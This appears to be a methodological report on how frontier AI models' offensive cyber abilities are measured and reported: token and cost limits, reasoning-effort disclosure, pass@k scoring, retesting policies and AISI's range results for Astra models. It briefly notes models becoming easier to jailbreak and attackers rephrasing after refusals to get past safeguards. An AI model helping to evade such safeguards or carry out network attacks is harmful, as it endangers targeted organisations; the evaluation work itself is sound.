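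The choice between a cost limit and a time limit mattered even more for the previous generation. With a $1 limit, Claude Opus 4.5 came last of four models, solving 0.4% of tasks while Gemini 3 Pro solved 4.7%. With a 30-minute limit and no cost limit, it came first with 13.9%, just ahead of Gemini's 12.5%. The other models kept their $10 limit in the time comparison, which may have slightly lowered their scores.

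In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared two cost limits using the same attempts. They ran each model three times on 39 Cybench challenges, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then replayed the logs and counted an attempt as failed if it had spent more than $0.80. This is the same method as reading *S*(*t*) at a lower limit, but with dollars in place of tokens. The agents did not know their cost limit, so it couldn't have affected their behavior.

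| Model | Success at $0.80 | Success at $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash shrank from about 20 points to 12. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 43.9% in both cases because its original limit was only $0.75, so the replay had no additional spending to remove. Its unchanged score therefore doesn't show that a larger budget wouldn't help.

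Effort differed between the models in this comparison. GPT-5.5 seems to have run Cybench at its default level, medium, while Opus 4.8's default is high. Opus 4.8 may also have run without thinking, which was off by default according to its documentation. The results show how well each model performed for its cost in the configuration tested. Opus 4.8 might have done better or worse with different settings.

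Kassianik and colleagues compared two effort levels for GPT-5.5 on a defensive test in which the agent answers 31 questions about recorded attacks by searching security logs. The model scored 81.0% at the default level and 81.4% at high effort, which cost 14% more. The difference in scores is far too small to distinguish from chance, and the result may not apply to offensive tasks, where additional spending helped much more.

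### Choosing a basis for comparison

Testers can compare models using the same number of tokens, the same spending or the same effort label, or they can run each model at its best setting. These comparisons measure different things, so a model can rank higher in one than in another even when both tests are sound.

**Matched token limits** show what each model can do with roughly the same amount of computation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend them for tracking progress, as long as testers compare models over a wide range of limits. However, models use very different numbers of tokens. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) ran ten agents on ten CTFs, and average use ranged from 8.8 million tokens per attempt for Grok Code Fast 1 to 58.1 million for MiMo-V2 Flash. Using more tokens did not reliably lead to better results. A limit of 20 million would leave Grok Code Fast 1 mostly unaffected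 but cut off many of MiMo-V2 Flash's attempts. Tokens are also not quite the same unit for every model, because developers divide text into tokens differently.

Comparing models at matched cost shows what an attacker or defender could get for a given budget. In the Cybench replay, GPT-5.5 was the best choice at either limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Opus 4.8 despite making about six times as many tool calls, because its tokens were much cheaper. However, developers can change their prices at any time, and a price cut would raise a model's score under a cost limit without making it more capable.

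AISI describes a related measure proposed by Irregular, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This measure can be very misleading when a model refuses tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol initially refused 106 of its 117 Cybench attempts and succeeded in 9.4% of them. Yet its cost per solved challenge was $0.42, the lowest of any model in the main comparison, because refusing used hardly any tokens. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol succeeded in 87.2% of attempts. The second run took place about two weeks later, so verification may not explain the whole change.

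Running every model at "high" effort shows what users would get if they chose the same label in each developer's settings. It is a poor way to compare developers, because the label can stand for very different amounts of reasoning. Matching labels makes more sense when a tester compares two checkpoints of one model or measures the effect of a model's safeguards. Even then, the tester should check token use, because a new checkpoint may reason more at the same level. The Cybench study doesn't show how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 compare at the same label, because it apparently ran them at different levels.

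Comparing models at their best effort settings is most relevant for deciding whether a model could be dangerous, because a determined attacker can also look for the best setting. But the best setting depends on the token limit. If models A and B in the invented example were two effort levels of one model, the lower level would be best at 2.5 million tokens and the higher one at 10 million. The limit therefore has to be high enough that the score has almost stopped rising. Opus 4.8 still gained a lot above $0.80 in the Cybench replay, so its 74.4% is better read as a lower bound on its best score.

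Such a test is affordable for narrow tasks. In the March study, AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per effort level, or just under $18,000 for five levels. Expensive models and high effort could cost considerably more. The tester would then need to run the best level again, because the highest of several scores is probably partly due to luck.

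A published comparison would be more useful if it gave a separate *S*(*t*) curve for each effort level instead of a single score. Readers could compare models at any token limit and see which effort level was best at that limit. If the tester also published the cost of each attempt as it progressed, readers could make the same comparison at any budget.

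## How precisely published cyber reports name what they tested

Readers can compare two scores fairly only if both testers publish their settings. Of eight cyber reports from 2025 and 2026, most give a token limit and the number of attempts, few identify the checkpoint, and none gives the reasoning-effort setting for a standard CTF or range test.

### What eight reports state

OpenAI, a developer, published two of the reports, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Irregular, a contracted tester, published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The other five are AISI's posts of March, April, May and July 2026 and the June paper by McFadyen and colleagues. The eight reports are the sources of several widely quoted scores, not a random sample, and more than half come from one institute, so they can't show how common an omission is across the field.

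A dash in the table means the text does not give the setting. Some of the limits and attempts listed for AISI's March and April posts come from McFadyen and colleagues.

| Report | Version, beyond the model's name | Reasoning effort | Limit per attempt | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | "Locked checkpoint" for outside testers; – for its own tests | – | 10 context windows | 16 (CTFs and ranges) |
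| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | Ultra in expert-led tests; – elsewhere | A token cap of unstated size (ExploitGym) | 5 (ExploitBench), 4 (SRE-Bench) |
| Irregular on GPT-6 Astra, undated | – | – | – | – |
| AISI, March 2026 | Models released by the end of November 2025 | – | 50 million tokens | 10 |
| AISI, April 2026 | – | – | 50 million tokens (CTFs), 100 million (range) | 5 to 10 (CTFs), 10 (range) |
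| AISI, May 2026 | Newer of two Mythos Preview checkpoints | – | 2.5 million tokens (CTFs), 100 million (ranges) | 10 (ranges) |
| McFadyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Newer of two Mythos Preview checkpoints | – for the cyber data | 50 million tokens (CTFs), 100 million (range) | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Month of release for some models | – | 2.5 million tokens (CTFs), 100 million (range) | 5 (CTFs), 10 (range) |

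The only effort level in the table, Ultra, comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system. OpenAI described this configuration quite fully. Astra ran in the standard Codex software with web access and could hand parts of the work to up to 64 subagents. It broke into a build of the browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

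OpenAI gave less detail about its automated tests. On ExploitBench, it wrote that Astra scored 100% "even at the lowest reasoning effort tested", but the text doesn't name that level. The omission matters little here because higher effort can't raise a score of 100%. It matters more on tests with room for improvement, such as ExploitGym, where OpenAI also mentions a token cap without giving its size in the text.

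AISI's July post shows how a missing effort level can affect a conclusion. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, based on which earlier closed model each open one matched. If AISI ran GLM-5.2 at maximum effort and Claude Opus 4.6 at medium, the gap would look narrower than it is, and the opposite settings would make it look wider. AISI also said it didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, but it didn't name the companies that hosted them. Hosts can choose their own default effort, as Tinfoil does.

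Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used all 96 tasks instead of 70. Repeating the test at a second effort level would have removed much of the remaining doubt.

The "Testing Configuration" section of Irregular's article describes only the three sets of tasks. On the largest, FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular did not state how many attempts each model had, or whether one success was enough for a challenge to count as solved. If one was enough, allowing more attempts would raise the score.

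The comparison between Astra and Sol is probably still sound, since Irregular used the same version of the benchmark for both. But another tester couldn't reliably add a third model to the comparison. Irregular's scores can also be hard to compare over time, because CyScenarioBench had 11 challenges when Irregular tested GPT-5.5 and 10 when it tested Astra, and neither Irregular's article nor OpenAI's card explains the change.

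### Precise about the test, vague about the model

In the Astra card, OpenAI described its cyber tests much more precisely than it described the models it tested. It said it used the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines, and explained why it had improved the public grader. It also disclosed that new scoring and infrastructure had raised ExploitBench scores slightly since the previous card, so readers know not to compare the old and new scores directly.

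OpenAI gives its usual warning that figures for older models may come from later versions, but the cyber section doesn't specify whether its results are for the July or the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The biology section of the same card is more precise. It states that SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards, and that the production classifiers were off for the capability tests. OpenAI also published its own biology scores with and without an adjustment for refusals. On one set of 60 questions, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals counted as successes.

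The cyber section doesn't mention refusals or state which safeguards were on. Readers have to consult *Path to Astra* for the level of access behind the charted exploit-development scores. OpenAI evidently knows how to report these details, so the two sections more likely differ out of habit than because the details are hard to report.

Descriptions of scaffolds are similarly uneven. McFadyen and colleagues describe the scaffold behind their cyber data, but AISI's July post doesn't describe its own.

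Other publishers do better on particular points. Anthropic reports the final snapshot by default, which is clearer than OpenAI's practice, although Anthropic was vague about which copy of Mythos Preview outside testers had. Academic papers can be precise about how a model was run, as *SWE-Test* by Shi, Lin and colleagues is.

### OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites CTF scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November to illustrate how fast models are improving. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) repeated both figures on the day OpenAI published them. OpenAI's post doesn't give the effort level, number of attempts or method of handling long histories for either score, though the system cards provide some of these details.

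Context handling changed between the two models. A context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to continue across several windows by compacting its history, and OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in the cyber tests. According to OpenAI, this helped Codex-Max complete more CTF tasks because it could keep making progress instead of "collapsing when the window fills".

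The **reasoning effort** may have changed too. OpenAI didn't name the level it used for Codex-Max's CTF tests, so readers can't tell whether both scores came from the same setting. For PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, OpenAI did report the levels: high for GPT-5 and extra-high for Codex-Max. VentureBeat reported that Codex-Max's launch results on coding benchmarks also used extra-high effort. If OpenAI also raised the effort for the CTF tests, the additional reasoning could explain some of the rise in score.

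OpenAI also ran all the dangerous-capability tests in GPT-5's system card at the highest verbosity it had trained into the model, above the "high" setting available to customers. Verbosity controls the length of the model's answers and is separate from reasoning effort. OpenAI warned that it can affect scores. The Codex-Max card does not mention the setting.

OpenAI probably used the same **number of attempts** for Codex-Max and its earlier models, but the evidence is indirect. It ran Codex-Max 16 times on each task and reported "pass@12", the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. It compared the result with those of its earlier models, which suggests that it had scored them the same way.

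The usual way to estimate this chance from *n* attempts with *c* successes is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 16 attempts and *k* = 12, a task that the model solved only once counts as 75% solved, and one that it solved twice counts as 95%. OpenAI wrote that it recorded the metric "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If this means that it chose the best 12 attempts, a single success would instead count as 100%. The choice affects only tasks that the model rarely solves, but a tester who wanted to reproduce the score would need to know.

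A pass@12 score can also be much higher than an average success rate. If Codex-Max had the same chance on every task, succeeding in about 11% of single attempts would be enough to reach 76%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so its average was probably higher than 11%, but the 76% is still not directly comparable with AISI's averages.

Irregular's results make the trend harder to interpret. It tested the locked checkpoint of Codex-Max on its own challenges and, according to OpenAI, found "similar or slightly reduced" capabilities compared with GPT-5:

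| Irregular's challenges | Solved by GPT-5 | Solved by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 18 easy | 17 | 17 |
| 17 medium | 11 | 9 |
| 6 hard | 1 | 0 |

Codex-Max solved 26 of the 41 challenges and GPT-5 solved 29, a difference well within chance. Irregular therefore found no improvement, while OpenAI's score almost tripled. One likely reason is that Irregular did not make full use of compaction. Irregular had the necessary scaffolding but too little time to experiment with it.

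Compaction is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. OpenAI also reported results from two other outside testers of Codex-Max, neither of which was testing cyber skills. METR did not find that the model performed significantly better with compaction than with its usual scaffold. Apollo Research found a slight improvement overall but worse results in some settings. GPT-5-Codex, released between the two models, had also reached 50% on OpenAI's CTF tasks without being trained for compaction, so nearly half of the rise happened before Codex-Max.

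OpenAI's range tests support the view that Codex-Max is a real improvement over GPT-5. GPT-5 failed all four of the older scenarios with published results, and Codex-Max passed all four. But OpenAI also allowed Codex-Max up to ten context windows in these tests. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and marked it as passed or failed, but didn't state how many successes a pass required.

The 76% is the more useful figure for someone who wants to know what an attacker could do with OpenAI's latest coding model, because compaction is part of the product. The trend is weaker evidence that the model would have beaten GPT-5 by as much in the same scaffold at the same effort. A score for Codex-Max with a single context window would show how much of the rise came from compaction. OpenAI can't extend the trend much further. Recent models solve nearly all of its CTF tasks, so it had retired them by the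 time of the Astra card.

### How often other reports leave out limits

The best count of unreported limits comes mostly from outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of benchmark scores, including papers, system cards, launch posts and leaderboards. These sources described 89 ways of running the tests.

| Setting | Sources that did not give it |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | 57 (93%) |
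| Cost limit | 57 (93%) |
| Time limit | 47 (77%) |
| Token limit | 42 (69%) |
| Attempts per task | 34 (56%) |
| Answers allowed per attempt | 28 (46%) |

These percentages do not measure cyber reporting, because nearly all the sources concern software engineering, maths, medicine or general knowledge. Only six entries are about cyber tests; all six come from AISI, and three give no token limit. The survey also did not record whether sources gave the checkpoint or the reasoning effort, the details most often missing from the eight cyber reports above.

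The percentages may also overstate how much is unknown. If a source gives no time limit, the testers may have used the benchmark's standard one, which a reader can look up. Testers who set no turn limit have no number to report, although writing "no limit" would still help.

Documentation can vary even within a single announcement. According to the survey, Anthropic gave a limit of 1 million tokens per task for Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench, but no limits for it on SWE-Bench Pro. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no limits for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-Bench Pro, it stated only that the model had one attempt per task and could submit one answer.

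Differences in units also make results harder to compare. McFadyen and colleagues had to convert SWE-Bench Pro's limits of 50 to 250 turns into tokens before comparing its results with their own. They checked how many tokens their own models had used after that many turns, and got a range of about 0.5 million to 16 million. The highest turn limit is five times the lowest, but the highest token estimate is 34 times the lowest, because the model rereads a longer record on each later turn. Someone without logs of token use could easily have assumed that tokens rise in proportion to turns.

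*Frontier Lag* (2026), a larger audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, did look at reasoning settings, but again mostly outside cybersecurity. Of 524 papers on models capable of reasoning, only 21.2% disclosed the reasoning mode anywhere in the text. Among 3,052 papers, 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. Papers on coding had the highest rate, at 2.42%.

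The second figure is low partly because a paper fails if it omits a single item. Almost three-quarters of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% disclosed tool use. If cyber papers are similar, many will describe the prompt but omit settings that could change the score more.

### Reasons for leaving details out

Security is the reason testers give most explicitly for withholding details. After Astra's attacks on real software, OpenAI withheld product names, detailed configurations and the workings of the exploits, because some systems might remain unpatched. Irregular left out technical details for the same reason. This is a good reason to conceal a vulnerability, but an attacker can't learn where one is from a reasoning-effort setting or a token limit. OpenAI gave its most complete description of Astra's settings in the section on the tests whose targets it kept secret,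 which shows that testers can publish settings without revealing targets.

Safeguards are harder to disclose in full. OpenAI keeps parts of its internal safeguards report private because they could help attackers, and a full account of which classifiers were running might also help them. For most comparisons, though, readers only need to know whether safeguards were on and how the tester counted refusals.

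Another reason Irregular keeps its tasks private is that later models could learn the answers in training if the tasks were public. *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company builds its scenarios from scratch and does not release them. Again, it could do this and still publish the model's settings. The same article acknowledges that the benchmark does not fully explore how inference parameters affect performance. Irregular therefore can't rule out that these parameters make a difference, so it would help to publish the ones it used.

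Outside testers often have little time. METR's work on Codex-Max took two weeks, and Irregular could not experiment much with compaction. A short test window is a good reason to try only one configuration, but testers should still report that configuration, since their software already logs most of the settings.

Checkpoints can also change during testing, and an outside tester may not know whether its copy is the one the developer will release. Even the developer's account can be unclear. OpenAI wrote that Apollo Research fully evaluated "the locked checkpoint" of Codex-Max and also ran its priority tests on "the locked checkpoint". A full evaluation should already include the priority tests, so OpenAI probably meant a different checkpoint in one of the two places. Labeling each checkpoint would prevent such confusion. The label could be arbitrary and reveal nothing about the weights, as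 long as everyone who tests the same weights gets the same one.

The most serious difficulty is that testers may not know which reasoning setting the model used. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tests models on a guessing game, gives an example from Google's switch from numerical reasoning budgets to named levels. A request to Gemini 3 that contained only a numerical budget ran at the default level, with no error message.

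The researchers wrote software that removes or replaces any setting the provider rejects, then records the change with the results. This helps only when the provider returns an error, so it would not catch the Gemini problem, where the request appears to succeed.

Token counts can reveal some of these silent changes. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, set reasoning budgets of 1,024, 8,192 and 24,576 tokens, as well as a setting that requested no reasoning. The researchers checked the logs and found that some models had reasoned even at that last setting. They compared results with and without reasoning only for models where they could confirm from the logs that reasoning was off.

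However, providers do not always report usable reasoning-token counts. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested models on wildfire tasks through an intermediate service that could drop or translate settings. The reported count was zero for the Claude models, which the researchers warn doesn't prove that reasoning was off. For open-weight models, the service reported no count. Testers in this position can still publish the setting they requested and say that they couldn't confirm it was applied.

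### The shortest useful record

Reporting standards already exist for related tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to describe their prompts, sampling methods, tools, scaffolding and resource limits, and to mention any fine-tuning. For several of these items, one statement can cover all the evaluations in a report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks testers to distinguish the resources they planned to use from those they used. In a cyber test, this could show that a model stopped long before its token limit, so a higher limit would probably not have helped.

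*M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, reports this information compactly. It treats each combination of model and reasoning setting as one configuration and adds the setting to the model's name, as in "-high" or "-medium". It also records which company served the model. Readers can therefore distinguish a model with reasoning turned off from one that does not reason by default.

For cyber tests, a record needs at least one entry for each layer of the configuration and one for the test itself. An invented example might look like this:

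| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | CTF suite, version 3, 71 tasks, run in August 2026 |
| Checkpoint | Label C-17, through the developer's API; not the released version |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off; refused attempts repeated up to three times |
| Reasoning | High effort requested; average of 6,200 reasoning tokens per call |
| Limit | 50 million tokens of all kinds per attempt; older history summarised |
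| Scaffold | Name and version; model told whether its answer is correct |
| Attempts and score | 5 per task; average success rate |

The reasoning entry needs both the requested level and the measured average. Another tester needs the level to repeat the run, and the average shows whether the level took effect. The average also helps when two developers use the same word for very different amounts of reasoning. If the provider reports no count, the tester can write that instead of the average.

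The tester may be unable to state the checkpoint's release status at first. The developer can supply it later by publishing the label of the version it released. If the developer changes the weights again, it can issue a new label so that readers know the old score is for an earlier version.

Two results match if all seven entries agree, apart from dates and small differences in measured tokens. If one entry differs, that difference may explain a gap between the scores, though the gap could also be due to chance. If such records had been published for GPT-5 and Codex-Max, readers in December 2025 could have seen that the two CTF scores came from runs with different context handling, and checked whether reasoning effort differed too.

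## How results are carried over to later versions

Developers often change a model after someone has tested it, and readers then apply the old score to the new version. Sometimes this is reasonable because the change had nothing to do with cyber skills, but in other cases nobody has checked whether the change affected those skills.

### What carry-over assumes

Applying a pre-release checkpoint's score to the released version means assuming that the last stage of training didn't change the model's cyber skills and refusals much. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they can't get the older checkpoint. OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 and its July card for the general release give the main cyber result in the same words, saying that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Readers can't tell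 from the wording whether OpenAI repeated the tests and got the same result or kept the earlier conclusion.

Carrying a released model's results over to an updated version means assuming that the update did not change its cyber skills. Updates usually have some other purpose, such as better conversation, but training that improves general reasoning or coding can also make a model better at hacking.

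Testers sometimes evaluate an open-weight model on the developer's own service before anyone can download it. Applying that score to the published weights assumes that the developer publishes the same checkpoint it hosted and that other people run it in much the same way. However, a hosting company can compress the weights to save memory or choose a lower default reasoning effort. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to stop it refusing or to make it better at attacks, so the hosted score may understate what a determined attacker could do with it.

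Failures are riskier to carry forward than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, solved it in every completed run. Later models usually repeat earlier successes, but not always. In OpenAI's "Firewall Evasion" range scenario, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. OpenAI counts one success in 16 trials as a pass, so a model that succeeds in 4% of trials would pass about half the time. Chance could therefore produce this pattern without any change in ability.

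### The rules on retesting

Developers' safety policies determine when a changed model needs new tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still cited in August 2026, defines two levels of cyber risk. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks given only a goal.

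OpenAI tests models for these capabilities before each "covered" deployment. An update is covered if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI's examples include an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability and the release of a model's weights. The rule has no numerical trigger, but in the December 2023 draft, OpenAI planned new tests whenever effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled.

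To keep up with more frequent releases, OpenAI uses "scalable" evaluations that it can run often, and occasionally does deeper investigations to check that those evaluations are still valid.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also published numerical triggers for retesting in 2024. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment once effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under its May 2024 policy, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025, it had replaced these numbers with a qualitative rule that a later version of a released model needs a new risk assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic has also revised its policy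 since 2024, so its fourfold figure illustrates how such triggers work but may no longer apply in late 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses both types of trigger. Developers who sign it must update their report on a model if a material change undermines the earlier case that its risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools and more computation when the model runs, so a higher reasoning-effort setting could require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company complies with the Code. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of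 its approach.

The Code allows a developer to carry over some results to a new model if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Carrying results over on this basis is reasonable only if the benchmarks could have revealed an improvement.

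### What developers reran

The August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna shows how a developer decides what to repeat. In its system card, OpenAI treated each area of risk differently:

| Area of risk | Tests described | Tests with August results | OpenAI's reason for not needing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 3 | Measured capabilities similar to the July models' |
| Biology and chemistry | 7 | 6 | The missing test could not change the rating |
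| AI self-improvement | – | 0 | Sol similar to the July version on general intelligence tests |

The reason for biology is the strongest because no result on the third test could have changed the outcome. OpenAI rates a model Critical in biology only if it meets the bar on at least two of three tests, and Sol had already fallen short on two.

OpenAI's reasoning for cybersecurity is weaker. It repeated its CTFs, its ranges and CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, on the August models. But it gave no August result for VulnLMP, the only cyber test it listed for the Critical level. In VulnLMP, a model tries to find vulnerabilities in widely used software and build working exploits. OpenAI concluded that the August models were below Critical because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July models, which were below Critical.

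Two of the three repeated tests were poorly suited to revealing an improvement. Sol's CTF score was already close to the maximum. In the ranges, a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, which hides most changes in reliability. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts passes a scenario 97% of the time, so an update that raised its success rate to 80% would almost certainly not change the published result. OpenAI's range table also leaves out the July models, so readers can't use it to check the claim of similarity. CVE-Bench is more informative because OpenAI scored it by the success rate of single attempts.

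OpenAI's conclusion was still probably right. It ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, so a low setting is unlikely to have hidden an improvement. Sol's scores on two biology tests also suggest that the update didn't make the model much more capable in general. They fell from 7.6% to 5.3% on predicting which proteins bind and from 13.7% to 12.6% on designing DNA sequences.

OpenAI ran the card's cyber tests on near-final checkpoints, so those results are also carried over to the released models. The released models' rating therefore assumes that the checkpoints were no more dangerous than the July models in the ways OpenAI didn't test, and that the final training changed little.

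To get a rough idea of how common carry-over is, consider four updates from 2026 for which developers have described their cyber testing:

| Update | Cyber testing of the changed model |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New tests, with and without safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August | Some tests repeated; "below Critical" carried over |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | New tests of skill and of willingness to help |
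| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | New tests, including for the Critical level |

Three of the four had new cyber tests, one had some repeated tests, and none relied entirely on the earlier model's results. For the last entry, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the tests it used to assess Critical capability. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold.

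This sample is too small to estimate how often developers carry results over, and it favours well-documented updates. A developer that carries over all its earlier cyber results has no new ones to publish, so those cases are easy to miss. For example, the August card includes the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant in its content-safety tests but not in its cyber range results.

A developer can also put the same weights into a new product. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A new scaffold can alter a cyber score, but a rule that requires retesting only when the weights change would not cover a product like this.

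### Equal success on Zero Energy

GPT-6 Astra's result on the Zero Energy range would have correctly predicted GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, but not its cost. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, covers both models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company with separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems, and the target administrator account is in the research domain.

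Mathur and Help Net Security give these results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem ended one more GPT-6 Astra run early. AISI left that run out of the success rate, which is reasonable because the problem was unrelated to the model.

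Both Astra models scored 100%, so the success rate could not have shown any improvement. The equal scores also don't prove that the models are equally reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate goes down to about 72% for GPT-6 Astra and 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so one could still fail much more often than the other.

GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 61% less. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives roughly $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model cost less because it finished sooner.

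A model can finish sooner because it takes fewer steps, reasons less at each step or runs on faster hardware. Faster hardware alone wouldn't reduce the cost, because customers pay for tokens. Diario TI reports that AISI calculated the costs from OpenAI's public prices. Unless GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens were much cheaper, it must have used far fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra, whose median run used 73.1 million.

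A stricter limit would have separated the two models' scores. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved at least 6 of 12, because half of its runs took 15.4 hours (the median) or less. GPT-6 Astra would have solved at most 5 of 11, because the other six took 42.6 hours or more. A spending limit of $200 would have had a similar effect. Scores at a single high limit, like AISI's, show what the models can eventually solve, but not how much sooner the newer one solves it.

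The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the median is estimated from only 12 runs, which varied widely. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, around a third of the median on both measures. A 95% confidence interval for the median extends from about the third-fastest run to the tenth-fastest.

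Even so, an improvement of roughly this size matters in practice. At the median costs, $5,000 would pay for about 12 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 30 by GPT-6.2 Astra. A security team would have less than a day to notice a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with nearly two days for GPT-6 Astra.

### Applying the result to the public version

According to Diario TI, AISI finished testing a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card four days later. That left little time for further training, so the released version is probably about as capable as the one AISI tested.

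Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Whether this happened before or after AISI's test makes little difference to the Zero Energy result, because AISI tested with the cyber safeguards disabled, but the timing matters to anyone estimating what an ordinary customer could do. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter limits and that access to cyber functions requires separate verification.

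We therefore can't infer from the 12 successes how often a customer would succeed. Since the model nearly always solves the range without safeguards, a customer's chance depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work, which AISI didn't measure in this test. Even a safeguard that rarely intervenes could stop most long attacks. If an attack takes 300 calls and the safeguards have an independent 1% chance of stopping it at each one, only about 5% of attacks would finish. Real attackers could do better, because they can learn from each refusal and rephrase the request.

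The router error also limits the result, because it let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network and so skip breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI described this starting point as "assumed compromise". The result is good evidence of what the Astra models can do once they have a foothold in a network like this one, but much weaker evidence that they could get in.

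Both Astra models had the same advantage, so the error doesn't explain why the newer one was faster. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the corrected range, one outside the network and one inside. To compare a later model with GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have to run both models in the corrected range.

Some other conditions also made the task easier than attacking a real company. The network had automated endpoint protection but no security team to respond to alerts. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results, and it regards its findings as a minimum.

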